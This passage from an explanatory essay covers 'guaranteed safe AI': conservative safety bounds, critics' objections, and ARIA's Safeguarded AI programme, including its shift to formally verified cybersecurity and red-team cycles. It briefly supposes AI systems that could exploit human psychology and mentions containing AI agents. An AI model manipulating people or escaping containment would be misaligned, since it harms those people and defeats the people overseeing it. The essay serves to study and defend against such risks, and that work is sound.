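Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a model can be sound without being complete. They argue that showing a virus can't infect people doesn't require simulating a human body. It would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, much as the lower threshold wastes storage. It is a good example of a cautious bound because it replaces an impossible calculation with a large but definite one. The test still requires a complete list of surface proteins and a reliable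 way to predict how they interact with the virus's proteins. It also covers only human infection, so a virus that destroyed crops could pass.

The supporters concede that their approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. They recommend it for domains with a solid scientific basis, such as power grids and supply chains, and expect AI systems to draft models that people then audit. Critics are frustrated that supporters use narrow, well-understood examples to argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general-purpose systems to argue that guarantees are important. Success with the narrow examples, they say, would not show that anyone can make the general-purpose systems safe.

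That criticism seems right about systems that talk to people. Some supporters present the approach as a way to use AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, and one critic asked how anybody would soundly over-approximate human psychology. The best available answer is to restrict the outputs so tightly that psychology hardly matters, but this avoids the need for a model of psychology rather than supplying one. The criticism is weaker for infrastructure. If engineers can prove that a power grid's software withstands any attack over the network, the proof also covers attacks by a very capable AI system, without anyone having to model that system's intentions.

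### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas in the sources discussed here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed at physical and operational systems. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams working on quantitative safety guarantees. According to ARIA's list of funded projects, the call for such teams gave energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as examples.

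ARIA has since changed the programme's plans twice. It first cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialised machine learning and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI was improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of physical applications and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus. According to ARIA's programme page, Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director, the existing physical projects will run to completion, and ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. These range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

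In cybersecurity, a conservative boundary can have unusually few drawbacks. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between critical systems, such as those that run water supplies. Unlike a reservoir, which can't refuse water, a firewall can drop any message it doesn't recognise, so a proof can cover every possible sequence of bits without making the firewall useless.

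Labour has been the main expense in verifying software. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of about 9,300 lines, took roughly 27 person-years. ARIA is betting that AI systems can do most of this work, since a simple program can check a finished proof whether a person or an AI found it.

ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals also draws an explicit boundary. It limits the claim that defenders can gain the advantage to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending bits to code running on hardware. This excludes attacks that trick employees or exploit misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels, through which hardware leaks information. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the cost. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have also broken into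 formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

The call provides for an independent team of attackers because a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may omit real attacks. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks developing and verifying a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. A successful attack can reveal an omission that no proof would have exposed, but the attackers can only try attacks they think of.

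Researchers at the University of York are working on a related problem. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that learned world models often leave out operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causal dependencies, although safety arguments depend on them. She proposes structural causal world models to represent these explicitly. As of June 2026, she had announced the approach but not yet described it.

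Physical systems remain a longer-term goal at ARIA. The team on one continuing project has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and is building mathematical models of how those chains operate. Ammann lists energy planning, medical devices and water operations among the possible later uses, but ARIA has not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027.
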